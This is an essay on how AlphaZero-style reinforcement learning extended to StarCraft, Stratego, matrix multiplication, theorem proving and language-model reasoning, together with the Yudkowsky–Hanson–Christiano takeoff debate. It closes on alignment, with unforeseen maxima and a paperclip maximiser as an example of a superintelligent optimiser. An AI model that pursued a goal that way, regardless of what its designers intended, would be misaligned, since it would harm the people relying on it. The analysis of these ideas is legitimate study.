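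A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with 150 moves in Go, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The paper's system, OpenAI Five, chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and processed about two million frames every two seconds, for a total of more than 10,000 years of play.

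In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This figure slightly overstates its strength, because it includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

OpenAI had simplified the game and added a fair amount of human knowledge. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the 117 heroes (the characters that players control), and hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The program also got rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, not just for winning. Berner and colleagues say these extra rewards, which AlphaZero had not needed, were important for successful training.

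Long games were less of an obstacle than critics might have expected. The program improved when OpenAI continued training it with rewards counted 6 to 12 minutes into the future. It could therefore learn from consequences that came thousands of steps after an action.

StarCraft II has even more possible actions, about 10^26 at each step. *StarCraft II* (Calderone, Keet and colleagues, 2017) reported that standard learning programs reached the level of a novice, and only in small practice games. Two years later, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presents it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. AlphaStar played under limits on its speed and view of the map that a professional player had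 approved.

But AlphaStar depended on human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how it first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of players. They also compared different uses of the human data in smaller training runs, on one map and with one race:

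| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing is rated 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418. The version without human data was therefore weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes reinforcement learning alone as reaching a high level in StarCraft II. That is hard to reconcile with these ratings, although the version without human data might have done better with a longer training run.

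Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will make it less likely to build them. To learn that aircraft are useful, it would have to hit on a sequence of thousands of good actions by chance. Human games give the program examples of such strategies.

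Self-play in StarCraft II can also cycle between strategies without improving, because strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. DeepMind addressed this by training a league of 12 agents, which also played against earlier versions of one another. Some trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Even so, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't show whether a person who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

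AlphaStar is good evidence for the critics who expected other games to need more built-in help. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program could learn Go without records of human games, but this result didn't carry over to StarCraft II.

### Self-play with hidden pieces

StarCraft II differs from Go in several ways, so it can't show whether hidden information alone makes human data necessary. The board game Stratego is a better test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. Games often last hundreds of moves.

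*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego without human games. Its developers left out search because it would have to estimate the probability of each arrangement of the opponent's pieces. There are about 10^66 possible arrangements at the start, far too many for existing search methods.

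In a game like this, a good player has to be unpredictable. A simpler example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If either player favours heads, the opponent can exploit this, so both should choose at random with equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. In ordinary self-play, the players may keep reacting to each other's latest habit without reaching the equilibrium.

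DeepNash avoids this by repeating three steps:

1. It takes a reference strategy and changes the rewards so that a player loses points for choosing a move more often than the reference strategy does.
2. It trains against itself on the modified game until its strategy settles down. The penalty prevents the endless circling.
3. It makes the new strategy the reference and starts again.

This procedure provably leads to a Nash equilibrium of the original game in simple games. DeepNash uses a neural network to approximate the procedure in Stratego. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon games site in April 2022 and came third in the site's all-time ranking. This is the level of a human expert, but not superhuman.

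This kind of training has since become much cheaper. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, another Stratego program, which was trained from scratch for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos also brings back search, using a separate network trained to guess the hidden pieces.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Its only reward was for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

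So hidden information and a large number of actions don't by themselves require human data or a big budget. StarCraft II has far more complicated rules than Generals.io, which probably explains why AlphaStar needed more help. But Straka and colleagues wrote a simulator that runs at over 40 million frames per second on one GPU, and few tasks outside games allow practice at that speed.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

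AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in October 2022, applied AlphaZero's approach to matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example in neural networks. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the search for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers.

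Take two matrices with two rows and two columns. Call the entries of the first a1 to a4 and those of the second b1 to b4, reading along the rows. Each entry of the result is a sum of two products. The top left one, for example, is

c1 = a1·b1 + a2·b3

The usual method therefore takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs some extra additions. This matters because a large matrix can be treated as a small matrix of blocks, so each multiplication saved is a multiplication of whole blocks.

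Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for such methods into a game for one player:

- **Position:** The board is a grid of 4 × 4 × 4 cells, one for each combination of an a, a b and a c. A cell contains 1 if the product of that a and that b belongs in that c, and 0 otherwise. At the start, eight cells contain 1.
- **Move:** The player picks a weighted sum of the a's and a weighted sum of the b's to multiply together, and decides which c's the product goes into. The game then subtracts the move's contribution from the grid.
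- **Score:** Each move costs one point, and the game ends when every cell is 0. There is also a penalty for running out of moves.

One possible move is to multiply a1 by b1 and add the product to c1, which changes a single cell from 1 to 0. The usual method is eight moves of this kind, which clear the grid for a score of −8.

Strassen's method includes a move that multiplies (a1 + a4) by (b1 + b4) and adds the product to both c1 and c4. This changes two cells from 1 to 0 and six from 0 to −1, so the grid has 12 cells to clear instead of eight. Six more moves can still clear everything, for a total of −7, even though this one looks like a mistake. As in Go, a player has to judge a position by where it leads. An empty grid proves that the method is correct.

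AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's main loop of search and training. The game usually has more than 10^12 possible moves, so the search considers only a sample of them. DeepMind also designed a new type of network for these grids and used symmetries of the problem. To get extra training examples, it added up the contributions of random moves, which produced grids with known solutions.

AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one from 80 to 76. ActuIA reports that versions tuned to particular chips multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than common methods, but Communications of the ACM judged the results more theoretical than practical at that point.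 In 2023, DeepMind followed AlphaTensor with AlphaDev, which built short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time.

AlphaTensor is mixed evidence for DeepMind's claim that its method carries over without much redesign. The main loop carried over to a field far from board games, but DeepMind (2022) said that the problem departs significantly from traditional games and needed several new components. AlphaTensor also doesn't show that the method works without Go's convenient conditions, because Fawzi and colleagues recreated most of them: exact rules, full information and a score that a computer could check.

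### Many tasks for one agent

AlphaTensor used a single network for matrices of several sizes, and what it learned on one size helped with others, but this is still a narrow range of tasks. DeepMind made a more direct attempt at a general system with XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate an enormous number of games.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how XLand builds each task from a landscape, a set of objects, other players and a goal for each player. Goals consist of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent has a first-person view of the world and receives a description of its goal.

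After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. It also played hide and seek and capture the flag reasonably well without practising them. However, an agent gets a point for each moment in which its goal is met, so it can earn some reward even if it plays badly overall.

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks had failed, so Stooke and colleagues had to keep generating tasks that suited the agent's current ability. In Go, self-play does this automatically.

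*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, January 2023) presented AdA, an agent that had to learn new rules during a task. In its version of XLand, objects can vanish or turn into other objects when they come close together, and the agent may not know what each combination does. It gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, although the world resets each time.

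DeepMind trained AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks, for the equivalent of more than a century of play. Like MuZero, it learned to predict policies, values and rewards a few steps ahead, but it chose its actions without a tree search. Its weights did not change during testing, so any improvement from one attempt to the next had to come from its memory of earlier ones.

AdA's scores rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Human players and AdA also tried 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA improved about as quickly as the people did, although the comparison is rough because some of them complained of lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in XLand.

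AdA weakens the objection that this kind of training can only produce narrow systems, because the trained agent could work out unfamiliar rules within minutes. It would also score better than AlphaZero on Chollet's measure of intelligence, at least within XLand. But its failure with the tool fits Chollet's prediction that a system trained through enormous amounts of practice will struggle with anything unlike what it practised. Every task also came from the same simulated world, with the same controls and a small set of shapes and colours.

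### Where the approach stands

Dreamer, another family of programs, applies a learned model to a wide range of tasks. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) explains that Dreamer practises on sequences of events generated by its model, instead of planning before each action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version, DreamerV3, handled over 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, which takes a long series of steps. But *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 collects them only occasionally, and a single model for all its domains remained future work.

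Dreamer has also learned outside a simulator. According to *Driving into the Future* (2023), researchers used it with unchanged settings to train four real robots to move around and handle objects. Training on real robots removes the need for simulated practice, but these robots worked in well-controlled laboratories.

The table compares how much of AlphaZero's approach each system kept.

| System | Tree search | Human games in training | One network for many tasks |
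|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI Five | No | No, but hand-made rewards and scripts | No |
| AlphaStar | No | Yes | No |
| DeepNash | No | No | No |
| AlphaTensor | Yes | No | Several sizes of matrix |
| AdA | No | No | Yes, within XLand |
| DreamerV3 | No | No | No |

Most of the systems furthest from board games do not use tree search, so their success is evidence more for deep reinforcement learning in general than for AlphaZero's algorithm. Ataraxos suggests that programs may use search again once they can estimate hidden information.

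Nearly all of them also relied on fast simulation. Berner and colleagues expected OpenAI Five's methods to work in any two-team contest that can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. That covers many games, but not surgery or running a company. The critics were wrong that the method needs exact rules, full information or short games, but right that it needs practice that is easy to repeat many times and a reliable score.

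A convincing test of these remaining conditions would give a single trained agent real tasks that outsiders choose after its training. They might have it use a robot to repair a bicycle, pack fragile goods and cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The agent would get no human demonstrations, no simulator built for the task and only as many hours of practice as a person would need, and people would judge the results. If it learned most of these tasks about as well as a beginner does, the lack of plentiful practice and automatic scoring would no longer limit what it could learn. If it succeeded only after engineers had built a simulator for each task, the method would still depend on people recreating the conditions of Go.

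## Whether general systems came from self-play or from human text

While DeepMind was applying AlphaZero's methods to new games, other laboratories built systems with much broader abilities by training large language models to predict text that people had written. The first systems that could translate, answer questions and write programs with one set of weights got most of their knowledge from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had become famous for learning Go without human games.

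### Why predicting text produces broad ability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text contains the right answers.

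Predicting text well takes many skills. The token after "17 × 3 =" depends on arithmetic, the next word of a translation depends on both languages, and the culprit's name at the end of a detective story depends on the plot. The network can't memorise all its training text, so it gets a lower loss by learning methods that work on many passages.

Text also gives all these tasks the same format. Engineers had to design different inputs and outputs for each game AlphaZero played, whereas a language model takes in and produces tokens whether the question is about chess or Go.

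Prediction also avoids the need for easily repeated practice and a reliable score, which were hard to do without in reinforcement learning. The text to practice on already exists in enormous quantities, and each next token shows how good the last prediction was. The drawback is that the network learns to write what people would write, including their mistakes. The loss doesn't reward it for finding a proof or a strategy that nobody has written down.

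### What this did to the earlier readings

Language models do not fit *Reward is enough* well, because their broad abilities came from a fixed collection of human data, which Silver and his co-authors had expected to fall short. They doubted that such a system could go beyond its data. That question remained open, and most of the later work on reinforcement learning for language models aims to answer it.

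Irpan's suggestion held up well, since laboratories later trained language models in the order he had proposed, first on human examples and then with reinforcement learning. Brundage thought transfer learning had not yet had its AlphaGo moment, and language models are the best candidate for it.

Yudkowsky concluded from the Go programs that general ability might need only a fairly simple algorithm. Language models fit that conclusion, since a network that predicts the next token is about as simple as he could have expected. He also thought AlphaGo Zero had shown that accumulated human skills were worth little, but language models get most of their usefulness from those skills.

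This is also a problem for Hanson's argument if, as Yudkowsky thought, it relied on accumulated knowledge to hold back newcomers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that such knowledge would hold them back only if AIs couldn't absorb it quickly, the way people do when they learn from each other. Language models absorb a large part of it from human text in one training run, instead of rediscovering it as AlphaGo Zero did with Go.

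### AlphaProof

DeepMind returned to AlphaZero's search and training methods in AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, this time adding them to a language model. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

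A position in this game consists of the facts established so far in a proof and the goals that remain, as Lean displays them. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by a step. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score better. AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and predicts the score, and a tree search uses both outputs, much as in AlphaZero.

AlphaProof's scoring is unusual in that it counts only the longest branch when a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof. If one part takes three more tactics and the other takes five, the score is −5, rather than the −8 that adding them would give. Two parts of four tactics each would score −4 for the same total work, so the program learns to divide problems evenly.

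Three stages of training produced the network:

1. It learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It tried to prove or disprove millions of statements and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

The last stage needed a large supply of problems. AlphaZero didn't need one, because every game of Go starts from the same empty board and self-play produces all the other positions. Mathematics has no such starting position. DeepMind therefore used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many variants, for a total of about 80 million formal statements. Bad translations did little harm, because if one turned a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof could still practise by disproving it.

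This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also continues training after seeing the problem. It generates easier, more general or otherwise related versions, practises on those, and then returns to the original. The table shows the share of problems solved on three tests.

| Computation per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam, an undergraduate contest |
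|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier result on the Putnam problems that Hubert and colleagues list is 5.3%. The bottom row of the table uses 360,000 times as much computation per problem as the top row but solves only about twice as many Putnam problems.

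At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The programs didn't work under contest conditions, because experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof ruled out most of the wrong ones.

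AlphaProof is the clearest evidence that AlphaZero's loop of search and training works in a field that people regard as intellectually deep. But AlphaProof was first trained on text, which Hubert and colleagues call an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller set of formal proofs. In this respect it is more like the 2016 AlphaGo, which also began by imitating people, than like AlphaGo Zero.

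It is also a narrow system that can only write Lean proofs. With the extra training, it solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research often requires new ones.

Within a year, a version of DeepMind's general language model, Gemini, had passed the score of the two specialised systems. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match, Hassabis (2026) calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He also reports that an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". The phrase is vague, and he runs the company that built both systems, so it's hard to judge how much of the Go programs is left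 in Gemini.

### Reasoning trained by verifiable reward

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a simpler method without tree search. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek then trained it on problems whose answers a program can check, without showing it how to reason through them. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the response had the required format.

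Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is then 0.25, which puts the right answers 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

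The training loop resembles expert iteration, but it has no search to improve on the network's choices. The model has to produce the better answer on its own, and the checker only selects it.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's responses were hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. This isn't surprising, since training rewarded correct answers, not readability. Users of a language model usually need to follow its reasoning, whereas in Go it doesn't matter whether anyone can follow the program's.

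DeepSeek therefore put human guidance back in. To make DeepSeek-R1, the model it released for general use, it collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a natural, conversational style. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected responses, about 800,000 of them according to the survey. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless. A simple program can't check those qualities, so DeepSeek used other neural networks to score them.

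DeepSeek added human examples to get from R1-Zero to R1, the opposite of what DeepMind had done to get from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. The approaches differ because people define what a good answer looks like, whereas the rules of Go define a win.

### Models that set their own problems

People still supplied R1-Zero's problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) instead has one language model both propose tasks and solve them. All the tasks concern short computer programs, so running the code shows whether an answer is right.

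As an example, take a program that doubles a number and adds 3. For the input 5, its output is 13. The method can turn this into three types of task:

- **Deduction:** The model sees the program and the input 5, and has to work out the output.
- **Abduction:** The model sees the program and the output 13, and has to find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** The model sees several pairs, such as 5 and 13, 1 and 5, and 10 and 23, along with a description, and has to write the program.

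To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model receives a few earlier tasks as examples and writes a new program with an input. The system then runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. For induction, the system takes an existing program, prompts the model for new inputs and a description, and runs the program to get the outputs. The system adds valid tasks to a collection that provides examples for the next round.

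The proposer fills the role of the opponent in Go, but nothing guarantees that its tasks will match the solver's strength. It could propose only trivial or impossible tasks, from which the solver would learn nothing. Any such scheme needs a way to favour tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time.

The "zero" in the name refers to the lack of human-written training problems. The process starts from a language model trained on a great deal of human text and code, and that same model writes the first tasks, so the claim to start from nothing is even weaker than it was for AlphaGo Zero.

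*SPIRAL* (2025) returns to actual games. A language model plays against itself in multi-turn zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *SPIRAL* concludes that this improves the model's reasoning in other areas, such as mathematics.

None of the AlphaZero papers could have tested whether self-play at games improves mathematical ability, because a Go network can't attempt a maths problem. A language model can play games and attempt maths problems in the same format. If practice at simple games does improve its mathematics, self-play can contribute to a general system and not just to a strong game player.

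However, maths scores could rise simply because the model learned to write longer answers, check its work or state its result in the expected form, and almost any reinforcement learning might teach those habits. The best comparison would be a model that gets the same amount of training on tasks that involve no strategy. A gain might also come from abilities the language model had before it played any games, and there is good evidence that this happens in similar training.

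### Whether the training adds ability or brings it out

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems. They compared models before and after the training, and gave each of them many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds within k attempts is

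1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of attempts can reverse a comparison between a model before and after training. In an invented example, the original model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with 1 attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | Over 99% | 50% |

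Training seems to have made the model much better when it gets only one attempt at each problem. But with 256 attempts, the original model can solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every benchmark in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts at each problem, was small, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the score on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

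A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The team also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never works because a program has to pass a series of tests.

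They then found that, on a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly everything the trained model could. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that training had made the model find good reasoning more reliably but hadn't given it any new reasoning.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. A distilled model with 7 billion weights scored well above the original no matter how many attempts they were given. So a small model can gain new abilities after its first training, but in these experiments it gained them by imitating a stronger model, not through its own trial and error.

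The algorithm explains much of this. The model learns only from answers it wrote itself, so a problem it never solves gives it nothing to reinforce. AlphaGo Zero didn't get stuck this way, because every game had a winner and the search kept finding moves the network would rarely have tried.

The difference between a new ability and an existing one is a matter of degree, though. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a model that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. AlphaGo Zero also started with random moves. With about 250 legal moves per turn, its chance of playing any particular sequence of 75 moves was about 1 in 10^180, and after training it played sequences of that length at a superhuman level. In that sense it learned something new. The original language models needed a few hundred attempts, or at most about a thousand, so training had a much smaller gap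 to close.

Closing this gap is still useful, because a person who asks a question wants one right answer, and without a checker it is hard to find the right one among 256 answers. The result matters more for the claim that language models can now keep improving themselves as AlphaGo Zero did.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. The largest model they tested had 32 billion weights, and they leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would let the trained models pull ahead. All six algorithms they tried left a similar gap. They suggest that the models explore too little or need to interact with an environment over many turns.

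*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original capacity if the tasks follow a planned order, or curriculum. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, training on it directly is practically useless. But training first on easier problems of the same kind might raise the rate to one in a hundred, which would give the model enough successes on the hard problem to learn from.

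AlphaProof provides some evidence for this idea, because its extra training on variants of a problem works like a curriculum. With this training, it solved about 15% more of the Olympiad and Putnam problems than with 12 TPU-hours of search. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the training also used up to 1,000 times as much computation.

Another AlphaProof result is closer to the test that Yue and colleagues ran, except that it varied the amount of search instead of the number of attempts. Hubert and colleagues compared versions of the network from different stages of reinforcement learning. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, and in this case the early versions could not reach that level even with vastly more.

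So the limit that Yue and colleagues found probably isn't inherent to reinforcement learning. AlphaProof had a search, a checker for every step, tens of millions of problems and 80,000 TPU-days of training, and most of the models Yue's group tested had far less. But these are again the conditions of Go, and recreating them for one field took enormous resources.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

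David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thinks that the reliance on human text is temporary. He and Sutton set out this view in an April 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience, and that the amount of experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems.

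The agents they have in mind would keep learning for months or years, whereas current models mostly stop learning once their developers release them. The agents would also use world models, internal simulations that predict the consequences of an action. MuZero's dynamics function is a small example.

Silver has since left DeepMind and started a company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, to build such a system. The company's aim, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". According to Fortune (2026), he is often considered one of the most dogmatic supporters of reinforcement learning, because he argued that nothing else could take AI past human knowledge.

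Investors have taken the plan seriously. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. In September it added six people it calls cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which counts slightly against the plan because AlphaStar needed human games to make progress in StarCraft II.

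Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and the agent has to keep updating it.

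If they are right, AlphaZero is a less useful model for future AI than Silver's company might suggest, because an agent that can't trust any simulator has to learn from real events, at the speed they happen.

The Decoder notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can go a long way. In *The Shape of the Ask*, the blogger rustj says other minds are a difficulty for the plan. Much of what a general system has to do, such as teaching or negotiating, involves people. To practise that in simulation, an agent needs simulated people, and the most realistic ones available are language models trained on human text.

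Hassabis expects AGI to need the understanding of the world in models like Gemini, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The results so far favour this kind of combination, since every system that has used AlphaZero's ideas to reason about mathematics in general has started from a network trained on human text. Silver and Sutton's prediction is about future systems, and nobody has yet built the agent that would test it.

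### How the debaters later judged their predictions

In 2021, before language models were widely used products, Yudkowsky said again that reality had proved more extreme than his own position in the debate with Hanson. He was unpleasantly surprised that such simple architectures could produce systems that generalise, and that these systems improved so fast with more computing power.

He had also changed his mind about the role of self-improvement, which had been central to his case in 2008. By 2021 he could imagine people scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without it, so he found it more plausible that AI might stay at that level for a while before a foom started. On this point, he had moved a little towards those who expected a more gradual takeoff.

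His verdict on Hanson is fair with respect to simplicity. Hanson had expected broad ability to need complicated combinations of many tools, but one network trained on one objective learned a very wide range of skills. Hassabis's plan to add planning and specialised tools looks more like what Hanson described, though it relies mostly on the general network.

Hanson's expectation that no single team would get far ahead has held up better. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. By early 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had published R1 and Kimi 1.5, which used the same kind of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's lead lasted months, and DeepMind's lead over other Go programs didn't last much longer.

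In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a new version of MuZero. It had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, while even the data-efficient version of MuZero had used 200 million, though it scored higher. Yudkowsky suggested that this result refuted Christiano's view, because it was a big jump in research that DeepMind cared about.

Christiano wasn't convinced. He was willing to believe an estimate that MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to match EfficientZero, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about twofold and fourfold, so another fourfold improvement roughly fit the trend. He also pointed out that few people were working on learning Atari games from so little practice, and that DeepMind had not designed MuZero for it.

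Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from a crowded, well-funded field rather than a neglected one. Christiano agreed that it did, and said he would count it against his view if a clever idea in an uncrowded field led to a big practical application of AI.

Investment since then has roughly matched Christiano's expectations. Reasoning models came from a field where many companies were already competing. Even the main bet against language models attracted $1.1 billion before it had a product, which fits his claim that investors fund a promising method well before it becomes important. But his argument with Yudkowsky was about what happens as AI approaches the point of transforming the world. Yudkowsky had always allowed that progress might look smooth until shortly before then, so this evidence doesn't settle the argument.

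Yudkowsky suggested in 2016 that the next sign might be a jump in machine programming, and this has mostly come true. Hubert and colleagues mention that language models trained with reinforcement learning have reached gold-medal standard at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Few people in 2016 would have thought an AI could do that. It's less clear whether the improvement was a sudden jump, as he described, because he didn't say how to measure one. The programs also learned largely from code that people had written, so their success supports his view that simple learning algorithms can go far, but not his low opinion of the knowledge humans had accumulated.

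## Whether a Go program can teach anything about aligning a general system

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Go programs hardly raise the problem, because their designers want them only to win. Yudkowsky and Christiano still used them to reason about more general systems. Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo as a small example of how a machine much smarter than people would behave. Christiano thought AlphaGo Zero's way of learning could be turned into a method for training such a machine safely. Researchers have since tested parts of both ideas.

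### What Yudkowsky saw in AlphaGo's moves

Yudkowsky's March 2016 post, which also contained his argument about one company jumping ahead, is mostly about how AlphaGo won its first games against Lee Sedol. Professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee had been doing well before AlphaGo took over. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking all along and that the professionals had misread the board.

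AlphaGo chooses moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. If one move gives it a 95% chance of winning by 20 points and another gives it a 99% chance of winning by half a point, it should play the second. Human players had expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead in territory. Yudkowsky calls this an unforeseen maximum, meaning that the best way to achieve a goal lacks a feature people had assumed it would have. The designer of a more general system could likewise expect it to reach a goal in a typical way and get a very different one.

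Yudkowsky's second idea is instrumental efficiency. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to people if they can't find any systematic way in which its choices fall short of its goal, even if it isn't perfect. He compares it to the stock market, where prices are often wrong in hindsight but an ordinary person can't tell in advance which way they will move. If a professional thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, the professional should conclude that X is worse than it looked or that Y is better.

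This affects how people should predict what such a system will do. People could explain an early chess program's moves by its quirks, such as moving the queen too often. With a modern program, he argues, the only useful explanation for a move is that it leads to a win. Similarly, to predict a smart paperclip maximiser, people should ask which action leads to the most paperclips and ignore its imagined personality.

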